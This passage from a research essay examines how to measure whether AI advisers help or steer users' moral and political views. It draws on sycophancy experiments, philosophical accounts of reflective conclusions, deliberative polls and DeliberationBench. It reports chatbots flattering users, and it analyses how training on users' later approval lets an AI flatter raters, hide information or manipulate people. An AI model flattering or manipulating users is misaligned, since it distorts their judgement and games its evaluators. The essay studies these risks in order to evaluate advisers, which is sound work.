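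The meaning of the 1.03 points therefore depends on the other model. An earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, reports that the "non-sycophantic" model in the live chat was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* similarly describes the comparison model for the imagined disputes as critical but polite.

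The baseline was therefore a critic rather than a neutral adviser. The one-point difference in people's sense of being right could have arisen because the sycophantic model raised it, the critic lowered it, or both. Cheng and colleagues write that a single interaction with a sycophantic AI "reduced" people's willingness to take responsibility. Their results support this compared with talking to a critic, but it may not be true compared with talking to nobody.

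A critical model is a defensible baseline for the imagined disputes, because the forum had found the person at fault. There was no such verdict for the real conflicts, and Cheng and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous types of situation, so some participants had probably behaved well. If the standard is an accurate view of who was at fault, the critical model steered those people away from it, and the sycophantic model may have helped them.

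The sycophantic model was more realistic because it endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do. The live experiment can therefore be read as estimating the effect of turning a typical chatbot into a stern critic. Users would probably not welcome that change, since participants rated the sycophantic model's replies higher in quality and were more willing to use it again.

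Rathje, Ye and colleagues found a similar pattern in politics. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. Brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable chatbots made them less so. The gap between the two kinds of chatbot is again the sum of two opposite effects, and the reported comparison is with another chatbot rather than with no AI. The paper was a preprint that had not been peer reviewed when PsyPost covered it in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*.

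Rathje and colleagues also found that a sycophantic chatbot's one-sided choice of facts drove its effect on attitudes, while its validation of the user drove enjoyment. *AI-Supported Information Seeking*, a preprint from August 2026, reports a similar pattern in an experiment on ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank the candidates instead of choosing one. Participants received AI search results that favoured or opposed the system, in a neutral or a highly sycophantic tone. The slant of the information strongly affected their attitudes, and the tone had a smaller effect. A developer who removed the compliments but left the selection of facts alone might therefore fix the less important problem. All four groups used AI, so the experiment cannot show whether the favourable or the unfavourable information changed attitudes more.

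### The influence that two models share

The main weakness of a tuned-model contrast is that it removes whatever the two models have in common. Suppose that, relative to no assistance, model A moves people by +10 points and model B by +6. The contrast between them is only 4. They also share a movement of 8 points, the average of their two effects, and this disappears in the subtraction. If S is the shared movement and D is the contrast, then

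effect of A = S + D/2  
effect of B = S − D/2

An experiment with only these two arms estimates D and leaves S unknown. The same contrast of 4 points fits very different situations:

| Effect of A | Effect of B | Contrast | Shared movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | +6 | 4 | +8 |
| +4 | 0 | 4 | +2 |
| +2 | −2 | 4 | 0 |
| −6 | −10 | 4 | −8 |

Adding an arm without AI, as the 2023 writing-assistant study did, would distinguish between these rows.

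This also weakens the argument from responsibility. Comparing two tuned versions of a model measures only the effects of the choices on which they differ. If a developer trained both versions to win users' approval, the effects of that decision cancel out, even though the decision was entirely the developer's. The effects of offering a chatbot for political advice cancel out too.

Comparing models from different companies doesn't solve the problem if the models share a bias, and they do share a tendency towards sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen, and found that on average they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. According to The Decoder, even the least sycophantic model was far above the human rate. Comparing any two of these models would show which one flatters more, but not the flattery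 they have in common. Cheng and colleagues think a common incentive may explain this tendency, because developers optimise models for immediate user satisfaction and users prefer agreement. It is plausible that models also affect opinions in similar ways, as the six models in the DeliberationBench experiment did.

Suppose three companies' advisers move people by 9, 10 and 11 points in the same direction, relative to no assistance. A regulator compares each adviser with the average of its two rivals, finds leans of −1.5, 0 and +1.5, and concludes that none of them has a serious slant. The second company then retunes its adviser so that it has no average influence. Its rivals still average 10, so its measured lean is now −10, and it looks like the most biased of the three even though the other two still move people by 9 and 11 points.

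### What makes a reference model neutral

Using a neutral model as the reference would avoid this problem, but comparing two models cannot show that either is neutral. A 4-point gap between a default model and a supposedly neutral one could equally come from a slant in either.

Fisher and colleagues checked their neutral model with the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social scale. The model scored near the centre and declined to take a stance on 76% of the questions. Yet its users moved in a liberal direction on the liberal-backed topics. Even if the chatbot caused only part of that shift, a model that states no opinions can change its users' opinions, for example through the facts it presents first.

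Users' impressions are not a reliable test either. Only 54% of the people who talked to one of Fisher and colleagues' biased models recognised the bias, and they were influenced about as much as those who did not. Rathje and colleagues' participants thought the sycophantic chatbots were unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. Someone who chose a reference model because users regarded it as neutral might well end up with a sycophantic one.

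Cheng and colleagues compared the 11 models with an outside standard, human judgements. On 2,000 posts where the Reddit forum had blamed the person asking, the models took that person's side 51% of the time. Using only those posts biases the test, because every disagreement with the forum then counts as sycophancy. An impartial judge who disagreed with the forum at random in a fifth of all cases would score 20%. A little random disagreement can't explain a rate as high as 51%, and the models also affirmed users more than humans did on general requests for advice, where the human rate was 39%. But the standard is still the opinion of particular people. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their human responses probably reflect American norms, and they do not present them as ideal.

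Several definitions of "even-handed" are reasonable for moral questions, and they can lead to different conclusions about an adviser's lean. Suppose a default adviser leaves people at an average of 56 out of 100 on whether eating meat is wrong. A version that gives equal space to both sides leaves them at 50. One that gives each argument space according to how many moral philosophers accept it leaves them at 58, and one that describes farming but declines to discuss the ethics leaves them at 44. The default adviser's lean is then +6, −2 or +12, depending on which version is the baseline. A developer can choose among these figures only by deciding how an adviser should treat a contested moral question, which further comparison between the models can't settle.

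## Comparing with what the person would conclude on reflection

Unlike the other four comparisons, comparing with what the person would conclude on reflection shows the direction of the adviser's influence as well as the distance. Moving the person towards that conclusion counts as help, and moving them away from it counts as steering.

Loeb's *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995) describes the everyday reasoning behind this. A thirsty person stops wanting to drink from a glass when they learn that it contains poison. Someone who wants to see a man hanged stops wanting it when they learn that he is the defence attorney, not the accused. In both cases the later desire seems better, apparently because the person knows more.

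If R is one person's reflective conclusion, the adviser's contribution for that person, compared with a situation b, is

|Y(b) − R| − |Y(AI) − R|

If we measure how far the adviser moves a person towards the conclusion they would reach on reflection, a positive number means help and a negative number means steering. Suppose two people would both rate "eating meat is wrong" at 45 without advice, but on reflection one would settle at 70 and the other at 20. The adviser leaves the first at 65 and the second at 25. The average rating is 45 without advice, with advice and on reflection, so comparing averages would not reveal that the adviser brought each person 20 points closer to their own reflective conclusion.

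The standard also comes from the person, not a columnist or a developer, and many philosophers think that matters. According to *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, the ends by which we judge someone's life must not be completely alien to their own.

### Who reflects, on what, and for how long

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls described a process that ends in *reflective equilibrium*. A person starts with their considered judgements, the moral opinions they hold with confidence and formed when they were calm and had nothing to gain. They look for principles that would explain these judgements, and where the two conflict, they revise one or the other until the principles and judgements agree. They might drop a principle because it implies something monstrous, or drop a judgement because no principle they can accept supports it. In the narrow version, the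 person only makes their existing opinions consistent, while in the wide version they also consider rival moral theories and the arguments for them. Rawls doubted that anyone could complete the process, and he left open whether different people would reach the same result.

*Ideal-observer* accounts rely on the reactions of an idealised observer instead of the person's own. Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 that moral claims are about how an ideal observer would react, meaning one who knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine all of them, and is impartial. The observer in Richard Brandt's 1959 version is a little more human, being informed, imaginative, impartial, calm and otherwise normal.

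*Full-information* accounts are again about the individual. In 1979 Brandt asked which of a person's desires would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly confronts the relevant facts. Peter Railton asked what a fully informed version of the person would want the actual person to want. This makes the informed self an adviser rather than a model to copy, which avoids some silly results. For example, a man furious at losing a squash match shouldn't walk over to shake hands just because his calmer self would, if he would end up hitting his opponent. *Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati 1995) calls the informed self an "Ideal Advisor".

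David Lewis and Michael Smith extended the approach from a person's own good to values and reasons in general. For Lewis, something is a value if we would be disposed to desire to desire it once we had imagined it as fully as possible. Smith held that people have reason to do what their fully rational selves would want them to do, and he expected all fully rational people to agree.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposes a goal for a future superintelligent AI. In his first example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and gives him box A does what he asked but doesn't help him. Yudkowsky's AI would predict what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. The third condition covers cases such as Fred's wish to kill Steve, which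 comes from a hatred that Fred himself hopes to outgrow. Yudkowsky adds the last condition because people don't form their values in isolation.

| Account | Who reflects | With what information | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rawls | The person, when calm and disinterested | Their own judgements and, in the wide version, rival theories and arguments | Until judgements and principles fit, which may never happen |
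| Firth | An impartial observer | Every non-moral fact, vividly imagined | No time needed |
| Brandt (1979) | The person | The relevant facts available in their day | Until the facts stop changing their desires |
| Railton | An informed version of the person, advising the actual one | Everything about the person and their circumstances | Not specified |
| Lewis | "Us", however wide that group is | The fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing | Not specified |
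| Smith | A fully rational version of the person | All relevant truths and no falsehoods | Until their desires are as coherent as possible |
| Yudkowsky | A predicted humanity whose members influence one another | Whatever the AI knows | From a moment's correction to many years of growth |

These baselines could easily give different verdicts on the same conversation. Firth's account probably favours a high rating for the duty to make sacrifices for people born two centuries from now, because an observer with no favourites has no children to put first. Railton's informed self may still love its own children most, and so may rate the duty lower. In the invented example, a defender who sets the reflective conclusion at 60 and a critic who sets it at 35 could both be right about the account they have in mind.

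Brandt's and Railton's accounts also address a different question from the one an adviser's critics are asking, since they mainly explain what is good for a person. Giving up meat might make someone's life lonelier and less pleasant, so an informed version of them who cared only about their own good could want them to keep thinking that eating meat is fine. For moral questions, the useful comparison is with what the person would *judge* on reflection, and Rawls's account is closest to that.

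### When the informed self is a stranger

Full information could change a person so much that their informed self no longer speaks for them. Rosati argues that a person's good must connect with what they care about, and that the Ideal Advisor may care about other things. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, gives the example of a woman who freely points out her friends' failings. To understand how that feels to her friends, her informed self must empathise with them, which the woman herself may be unable to do. The informed self would presumably tell her to be kinder, but she may find that advice no more compelling than someone who hates chocolate would find the wishes of an imaginary self obsessed with it.

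In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) considers that an informed self might despise the limited person it came from and wish that person dead. He also says, in a point Murphy (1999) quotes, that the limitations these accounts remove help shape our ability to value things as we do. Someone who had experienced every possible friendship might not value any of them the way ordinary people value theirs.

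Railton's advisory arrangement is a partial answer, since the informed self must consider what it would want for someone in the actual person's position. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies to Rosati that a person's motivations include their ideals. If the blunt woman would like to be a better friend, she already has a reason to listen. Norlin observes that Rosati's arguments apply only to *full* information, so an account based on everything the woman is capable of knowing might avoid them.

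Yudkowsky deals with the problem by measuring *distance*, his term for how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the present person. Fred would agree at once that he wants box B. He might need years of education to see the point of another conclusion, and might find a third incomprehensible. Yudkowsky thinks a human friend helping Fred should go no further than what Fred would readily accept, and should defer to him if he has heard the argument and still disagrees.

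This limit would be sensible for judging an AI adviser, but a reflective self that stays closer to the actual person can correct less, even though it represents them better. A contented slave-owner might not readily accept any argument against slavery. Yudkowsky wants his AI to look further ahead for this reason, and worries that some ordinary practice of today will horrify our descendants. A critic who uses the reflective conclusion has to say how far ahead to look, because the verdict on the most contested moral questions may depend on that choice.

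### When the order of reflection matters

Sobel's main argument concerns how an informed self could learn what different lives are like. *Against utilitarianism*, an online reconstruction of the argument, describes two ways. The informed self could live through the lives one after another, but the earlier lives would change how it experienced the later ones. Someone who remembers ten years in a city cannot find out what village life is like for a person who has never left the village. Alternatively, the informed self could forget each life before starting the next, but it would then judge the lives from several different perspectives, and those judgements might not agree.

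Rosati thinks the comparison may be incoherent, because an adviser able to appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of determined obtuseness would have to be so changeable that it had no personality of its own with which to prefer either. In 1988 David Velleman found a related gap in Brandt's account, which required facts to be presented vividly but gave no reason to treat one presentation as the right one. The same fact can be presented as a statistic, a photograph or a story, and each may produce a different desire. For example, someone could hear how many pigs a farm slaughters each year or watch the slaughter.

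Among defenders, Norlin points out that Rosati shows that the Ideal Advisor is hard to imagine, not that it is impossible. *Against utilitarianism* also describes two theses from 2006. In one, Stephen Campbell argues that a ranking of lives can be accurate without being perfectly precise, much as people compare ice cream flavours well enough. In the other, Anton Tupa denies that judging a life requires adopting the viewpoint of the person living it.

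These replies are fairly good for Sobel's and Rosati's problem, which is about comparing whole lives. They help less with moral questions, because order can matter even when the person only has to think. Here is an invented case. Nadia has two convictions, each with a firmness of 6 out of 10:

* It is wrong to support the suffering of animals for the sake of a minor pleasure.
* There is nothing wrong with eating meat.

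She reflects by two rules. When she examines a conviction and finds that it fits her reactions to particular cases, its firmness rises by 2. When two convictions conflict, she revises the weaker one. At some point she learns that most of the meat she eats comes from animals that suffered badly, and that she could eat well without it. She can then no longer keep both convictions unchanged.

Suppose she starts with her conviction about suffering. She thinks about people who pay to watch dogfights, finds that the conviction fits, and now holds it at 8. Then she learns about the farms. Her conviction about meat is still at 6, so she gives that one up and rates "eating meat is wrong" at 85.

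Suppose instead that she starts with her conviction about meat. She thinks about family dinners and farmers she admires, and that conviction rises to 8. When she learns about the farms, she revises her conviction about suffering, deciding that it was really about people who enjoy cruelty. She ends with a rating of 20.

Checking her work doesn't help. From 85, she can see that the family dinners would have been just as happy without the roast. From 20, she can still condemn dogfights, because the spectators enjoy the cruelty. In both cases she has used the same facts and the same rule, and her judgements fit her principles. A careful person should try both orders, but that would leave her with two answers and no obvious way to choose between them.

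Nadia's reflective conclusion is therefore a range, or at least two endpoints, 85 and 20. The table applies both to three people who could also end at either.

| View without the adviser | View after the adviser | Movement towards 85 | Movement towards 20 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | +10 | +10 | Help |
| 40 | 60 | +20 | −20 | None |
| 80 | 98 | −8 | −18 | Steering |

The baseline still works when both endpoints lie on the same side of a person's view. In the middle row it gives no verdict, although the adviser moved that person furthest. The more ways of reflecting a critic accepts as reasonable, the more often the baseline will give no verdict. If the acceptable endpoints cover most of the scale, it can rarely count against an adviser.

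One could accept the lack of a verdict as the correct result. A commenter on *Against utilitarianism* argues that if some of a person's informed selves recommend one life and some another, perhaps neither life is better. Similarly, Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave options open and wait for people to decide when the extrapolation has a lot of *spread*, his term for unpredictability. He would also give doubtful extrapolations more weight as warnings than as instructions.

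An AI adviser, though, often chooses which consideration to raise first. If it asks Nadia about dogfights before it mentions family dinners, it may settle which of two defensible conclusions she reaches, even though every statement it makes is true. A developer could then correctly say that she ended where reflection might have taken her, but could have said the same if the adviser had led her to 20. For people like Nadia, it would make more sense to judge whether the adviser let them see that they could have started with a different consideration.

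How many people are like Nadia is an empirical question that the philosophers' arguments cannot settle. For some questions the range may be narrow. If Nadia ate meat only because she falsely believed she would fall ill without it, she would probably reach the same conclusion in either order.

### Choosing the idealisation

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's best guess was once that a person should value whatever an idealised version of them would value. In *On the limits of idealized values*, he explains why he now doubts that this gives anyone an authoritative standard. Besides indeterminacy, which Nadia's case illustrates, he identifies problems of circularity and "passivity".

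The circularity arises because someone must decide which changes to a person count as improvements. They must decide, for example, whether the reflective Nadia should be calm or whether some anger would help her see an injustice, and whether she should watch the slaughter. Leaving these decisions to Nadia as she is now would rely on wishes that reflection was supposed to correct, and consulting her improved wishes would mean choosing the improvements beforehand. Yudkowsky accepts that the process has to start somewhere. His programmers would write a decent first procedure and use it to work out what procedure people would prefer. He hopes that different starting procedures would lead to much the same result, but accepts that they might not.

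Carlsmith uses "passivity" to mean treating one's values as facts to look up about a hypothetical being, when one has to decide some of them. He imagines choosing whether to create a world full of happy puppies, whose appeal he can at least see, or the favourite world of an immensely enhanced version of himself, which he cannot understand.

Yudkowsky would not believe a politician who claimed to be following someone's real will while that person was protesting. An AI developer's claim that users would agree with the adviser if they thought about it deserves no more credit, unless the developer has evidence of what users conclude when they do think about it.

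David Enoch, whom *Against utilitarianism* quotes at length, asks why anyone should idealise at all. It makes sense to check the batteries before trusting a watch, because the watch is meant to track a time that doesn't depend on it. If the watch's reading determined the time, it would be right even with flat batteries. Similarly, if moral truths exist independently of what people think, careful reflection is a way of finding them. But if a person's attitudes create their values, Enoch sees no similar reason to prefer the careful attitudes to the careless ones.

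A defender can reply that the person's own aims supply the reason. People who ask for advice about right and wrong usually want to avoid mistakes by their own standards, whatever the ultimate nature of morality. This is compatible with Carlsmith's view, on which people can make mistakes about how to get what they value and can decide how much authority to give hypothetical versions of themselves. But he thinks they cannot find a version whose authority doesn't depend on that decision.

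Nearly every account in the table requires the person reflecting to have true beliefs, so the choice among them matters little for the factual part of a moral question. By almost any of these standards, an adviser that misinforms Nadia about farms is steering her. The accounts differ on what else to change in her, such as her partiality, emotions or character, and a critic who chooses among them is already taking a position in ethics.

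### Asking people whether they are glad they changed

It would be much simpler to ask people afterwards whether they endorse the change in their views. They know more by then, and nobody has to invent an idealised version of them.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of what can go wrong, in which an AI can either leave a user called Bob alone or show him conspiracy theories. One exposure turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and he returns to normal if the AI then leaves him alone. The original Bob assigns +10 to each step in which the AI does nothing and −100 to each step in which it shows him conspiracy theories. The influenced Bob assigns −100 to doing nothing and +100 to showing him conspiracy theories. The table gives totals over three steps.

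| Judge | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | +30 | −300 |
| Influenced Bob | −300 | +300 |

Each version of Bob judges the whole sequence, including the steps when he was the other version, and the two reach opposite verdicts. If researchers question Bob after the influence, he will say he is glad of it. Even if each version scores only the steps he lives through, the AI still does better by influencing him. The first exposure scores −100 and the next two add 200 in total, so the AI scores +100 by influencing him and +30 by leaving him alone.

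Carroll and colleagues conclude that rewarding an AI for people's final evaluations gives it "carte blanche" to influence them. They think this resembles the usual way of training language models on human preferences, in which raters compare replies after reading them. A model can do well by flattering the raters or hiding information from them. The favourable ratings that participants gave to sycophantic and conspiracy-promoting AIs fit this pattern.

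Letting the original self decide fails too. Carroll and colleagues show this with a different story that uses the same ratings. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI trainer can leave her alone or nudge her to exercise. While tired, she doesn't want nudges. Once she has exercised, she wants the AI to nudge her, even when she is tired. Many people would side with the later Diana and the earlier Bob, but the two cases are mathematically identical. The ratings leave out whatever distinguishes the cases, so no rule that uses only the ratings can get both right.

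A critic could count influence as help only if every version of the person prefers it to no influence. Carroll and colleagues develop this idea and admit that it is very cautious. For both Bob and Diana, only doing nothing meets this standard. Letting one version judge is less restrictive, and they list Yudkowsky's proposal as an example. But someone must then decide which version should judge. They also warn that serving the chosen version's wishes can turn the person into someone who no longer shares them. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will hate it if he becomes one.

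Later approval is especially weak evidence on moral questions. If Fred takes box A, he will find out that it is empty and can then judge the advice. Someone whom an adviser persuades that eating meat is wrong can't check the advice that way. They will probably be glad to have seen the truth, because believing that something is wrong normally includes thinking it good to have realised it. Someone persuaded that eating meat is fine will likewise be glad to have dropped a needless worry. Regret is more informative than approval, because people who regret a change are judging against the direction in which the adviser pushed them. But regret will be rare whether the adviser is good at its job or good at manipulation.

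## Attempts to estimate the reflective conclusion

Nobody can observe a reflective conclusion, so researchers who want to use one as a baseline need a substitute. The most developed is the *deliberative poll*, which measures how the views of a random sample of citizens change after they have information, time and a chance to debate with others. This estimates the conclusion of the public as a whole. For individuals, the evidence comes from experiments in which people revisit choices that break their own rules, pause before making a moral judgement, or think an issue through with or without an AI.

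### How a deliberative poll works

The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling in the 1980s as a five-step method for finding out what the public would think about an issue if people had the time and resources to consider it more deeply.

1. The organisers draw a random, representative sample of citizens and ask for their opinions on a set of proposals.
2. They give the participants briefing materials that aim to be accurate and balanced.
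3. The participants discuss the proposals in small, moderated groups.
4. They put questions to experts who disagree with one another.
5. The organisers ask for their opinions on the same proposals again.

If the sample resembles the public, the change between the two sets of answers estimates how the public's views would change under the same conditions. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) points out that this estimate is counterfactual, since it describes a better-informed public that does not exist.

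The participants are much less idealised than the imaginary selves in the philosophers' accounts. They know what is in the briefing and what the experts tell them, and they keep their own characters and loyalties. The rest of the public can therefore recognise themselves in the participants, but the participants may also keep prejudices that longer reflection would have removed.

### DeliberationBench

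*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) judges AI influence against the results of four American deliberative polls, held between 2019 and 2023 with 393 to 962 participants each. The polls covered taxes and benefits, climate and energy, voting reform, and how AI chatbots should behave. The paper uses 65 proposals from these polls, grouped into 12 topics.

They then recruited 4,088 other Americans and randomly assigned each to one topic and one of six AI models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Llama 4 Scout). Participants rated the proposals in their topic from 0 to 10, talked to the model for about 10 minutes and rated the proposals again. Three quarters discussed the topic, while a control group chatted about travel. The researchers encouraged people to treat the model as a discussion partner and did not tell the models to persuade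 anyone, so these conversations resemble ordinary advice more closely than those in the levers experiments.

Each proposal has two figures, the average change in the original poll and the average change after talking to an AI. If AI conversations influence people in the way deliberation does, the proposals that gained most support in the polls should also gain most after the conversations. They broadly did, both for the proposals on American policy (p = 0.02) and for those on chatbots (p = 0.01). A p-value of 0.02 means a pattern at least this strong would appear about one time in fifty if there were no real association. In the control group, the researchers found no evidence of an association for either set (p = 0.46 and 0.26).

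However, people's views spread further apart after the AI conversations. The standard deviation rose by 0.11 points for the policy proposals and 0.10 for the chatbot proposals, whereas it had fallen by 0.13 in the original polls. Deliberation in those polls had also narrowed the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican by 0.31 points. After the AI conversations, the gap was 0.03 points wider, a change too small to distinguish from zero.

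Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may be responsible, because a chatbot is more likely than a stranger with opposing politics to tell people what they want to hear, but they did not test this. The AI conversations may not have increased the spread at all, since the difference from the travel chats was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). There is stronger evidence that the AI conversations failed to reduce disagreement.

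### What an association across proposals shows

The association is evidence against the serious worry that chatbots push the public in directions unrelated to where informed discussion would take it. But the association is compatible with quite different kinds of influence, as an invented example shows. The figures in the example are average changes on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Proposal | Deliberative poll | Adviser A | Adviser B |
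|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.0 | +0.2 | +2.0 |
| 2 | +0.5 | +0.1 | +1.5 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | +1.0 |
| 4 | −0.5 | −0.1 | +0.5 |

Both advisers' effects correlate perfectly with the poll. But adviser A moves people only a fifth as far as deliberation does, and adviser B makes people one point too favourable to every proposal. On the fourth proposal, adviser B moves people in the opposite direction from the poll. Correlation stays the same when a constant is added to every value in a column or every value is multiplied by a positive constant, so measuring the size of the influence requires comparing the changes themselves.

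Averages can also match when some individuals moved the wrong way. The measured increase in spread was small, which is evidence against large movements towards opposite extremes. Hewitt and colleagues also found that the association held within groups defined by party and by initial attitude. But they could not follow the same person through both a poll and an AI conversation, so they cannot say how close any individual came to their own reflective conclusion.

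The 65 proposals provide fewer than 65 independent tests. Eight are about alternative energy sources, and someone who becomes more supportive of solar power will probably become more supportive of wind power too.

Hewitt and colleagues attribute the changes to discussing the issue rather than thinking about it independently or using a chatbot. Like other active controls, the travel chat helps rule out an effect of using a chatbot, but not an effect of thinking about the issue independently. The control group was only a third as large as the discussion group, which makes an association harder to detect there. A direct test of whether the association was stronger in the discussion group would be more convincing than finding it in that group and not in the control group.

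Hewitt and colleagues reject using their benchmark as a training target. An AI can produce the same changes as a deliberative poll by different means, and some influence may be better than a poll's, for example if an AI gives people a relevant fact that the briefing left out. Training would make the first problem worse, because a developer who rewarded a model for moving people towards 65 known results would also reward flattery and false claims whenever those worked. They would instead use the benchmark for monitoring and investigate large departures from it case by case, especially any that benefit the company that built the model.

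### Are the polls a good standard?

The case for the polls is that people can accept the procedure without agreeing on the answer. Supporters and opponents of a carbon tax might both agree that a fair discussion is a good way to form a view on it, but that agreement depends on the discussion being fair.

Hewitt and colleagues accept that nobody can write the briefing from a "view from nowhere". The briefing may matter more than the discussion that follows. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) cites research on citizens' juries by Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer, which found that attitudes shifted more while people gathered information and reflected than during the formal discussion. If a briefing overstates the cost of nuclear power, an adviser that gives the correct figure will appear to be leading people astray. The organisers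 also decide which proposals people vote on. Revel and Pénigaud observe that participants must choose from a fixed list, while most policy problems are open-ended.

Group pressure is harder to detect than a factual error. Views in a group may converge because members hear good arguments, or because they want to get along or defer to the most confident speaker. Good arguments or group pressure could explain why views converged in the polls but not in the AI conversations. An adviser that doesn't produce this convergence may lack something valuable, or may be free of pressure to conform.

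Polls also go out of date. *DeliberationBench* leaves out immigration and some other issues because the relevant information had changed since the last poll. Its designers prioritized recent polls on stable topics, even when other topics were more important in public debate. They expect many of the remaining proposals to need new polls soon. The questions about chatbots may age fastest, since the poll behind them dates from 2023.

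Few of the proposals are about moral questions. Just over half are about how AI chatbots should behave, for example how predictable they should be. The rest cover topics such as tax credits for low-paid workers, ranked-choice voting and how soon to stop burning coal. Some of the chatbot proposals have a moral side. One is about whether people should be able to use chatbots in their relationships with others who don't know that an AI is helping, which is partly a question about deception. None of the proposals is about whether eating meat is wrong or what we owe to future people.

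A deliberative poll on eating meat would be possible, and in one respect its results would last longer than those of a poll on immigration, because the main arguments about whether animal suffering matters have changed much more slowly than the facts about farming. Balance would be harder to achieve, for the same reason that an even-handed model is hard to define. The organisers would have to decide how much space to give the view that animals have no moral standing, and they couldn't settle that by checking facts.

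The result would also have less authority over an individual. A vegetarian can accept that a fair process should settle a country's farming policy and still deny that the average view of several hundred citizens shows what that vegetarian would conclude. Hewitt and colleagues add that their standard comes from Western liberal democratic traditions, and that people from other traditions may have a different idea of desirable influence.

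### Showing people their own inconsistencies

Another approach is to find a conflict within one person's views and let that person resolve it. In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), the economists Nielsen and Rehbeck did this with rules for making choices. Their three-stage experiment had 110 participants, mostly students, who could win up to $30 in lotteries.

In the first stage, participants decided which of several rules they wanted to govern their choices. One was transitivity, which requires someone who picks A over B and B over C to pick A over C. Participants who adopted a rule gave up some control, because it might later determine their choice of lottery. They adopted the six standard rules about 85% of the time. To check that people weren't just agreeing with everything, the researchers also offered the opposite of each rule, such as one requiring someone who picks A over B and B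 over C to pick C over A. Participants adopted these only about 10% of the time.

In the second stage, participants chose between lotteries that tend to make people break the rules. Those who had adopted a rule broke it about as often as those who hadn't (30% and 24% of the time). In the third stage, the researchers showed them each rule they had broken beside the choices that broke it. Participants could then change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything alone. They changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases, dropped the rule in 13% and left the conflict in place in 37%.

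Nielsen and Rehbeck treat a changed choice as the correction of a mistake, because people made it with more information than before. By that reasoning, the revised choices are closer to a reflective conclusion than the original ones. The researcher doesn't have to know the right answer or decide which of the conflicting choices should change. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) used a similar procedure with 596 students making hypothetical decisions about investing for retirement. The students' reconsidered choices were on average more consistent with almost all the rules tested.

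But people may change an answer only because someone has pointed out a conflict. Comparing each rule with its opposite tests for this, since nobody should want to change a sensible choice to fit a silly rule. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reanalysed the data for each rule separately and found that people were more willing to revise their choices to fit the standard rule than to fit its opposite in only two cases out of six. These were transitivity and the rule that an option chosen from a set of three should still be chosen when one of the losing options is removed. A new experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for the second rule, though the effects were smaller.

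Under independence, one of the other four rules, someone who prefers one lottery to another must still prefer it when both are mixed with the same third lottery. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's own online experiment, people changed 31% of the offending choices to fit this rule and 31% to fit its opposite. Bayle and colleagues think that people may fail to recognise violations of the more complicated rules even when someone shows them. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) raises the alternative possibility that people break a rule on purpose, and notes that experiments of this kind involve some "education" or "preaching".

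Researchers could adapt the method to moral questions by asking people whether it is wrong to cause suffering for a minor pleasure, collecting their judgements about particular meals and sports, and showing them any conflicts. This would be close to the narrow version of Rawls's reflective equilibrium. But researchers would lose the check that the opposite rules provide, because the opposite of a contested moral principle is usually a principle that some thoughtful people accept. They would also often have no single conclusion to use as a baseline if people left more than a third of the conflicts unresolved, as they did with lotteries.

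### Order effects among philosophers

In the invented case, Nadia reached opposite conclusions about meat depending on which of her convictions she examined first. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether training or reflection protects people from a similar effect. They gave moral puzzles to 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

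Each person judged two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar. In one, called Switch, a person diverts the boxcar onto a side track, where it kills someone else. In the other, the person either pushes a hiker (Push) or drops someone through a trapdoor (Drop) into the boxcar's path. Switch and Push were rated morally equivalent by 24% of people when Switch came first and 45% when Push came first. For Switch and Drop, the figures were 46% when Switch came first and 70% when Drop did.

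Participants also chose between a safe and a risky response to a disaster, and the wording made a large difference. When the options described how many people would die, 79% of the philosophers and 83% of the other academics chose the risky response. When equivalent options described how many would be saved, 32% of the philosophers and 43% of the other academics did.

The researchers told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the others, with a median of 98 seconds on the first boxcar case compared with 49. This changed their judgements, with only 39% rating the two boxcar cases as equivalent, compared with 54% of the others. But the order of the cases and the wording of the disasters influenced their judgements as much as those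 of the others. The researchers also did not find smaller order effects among philosophers who specialised in ethics, knew the puzzles well or said they already had a stable opinion.

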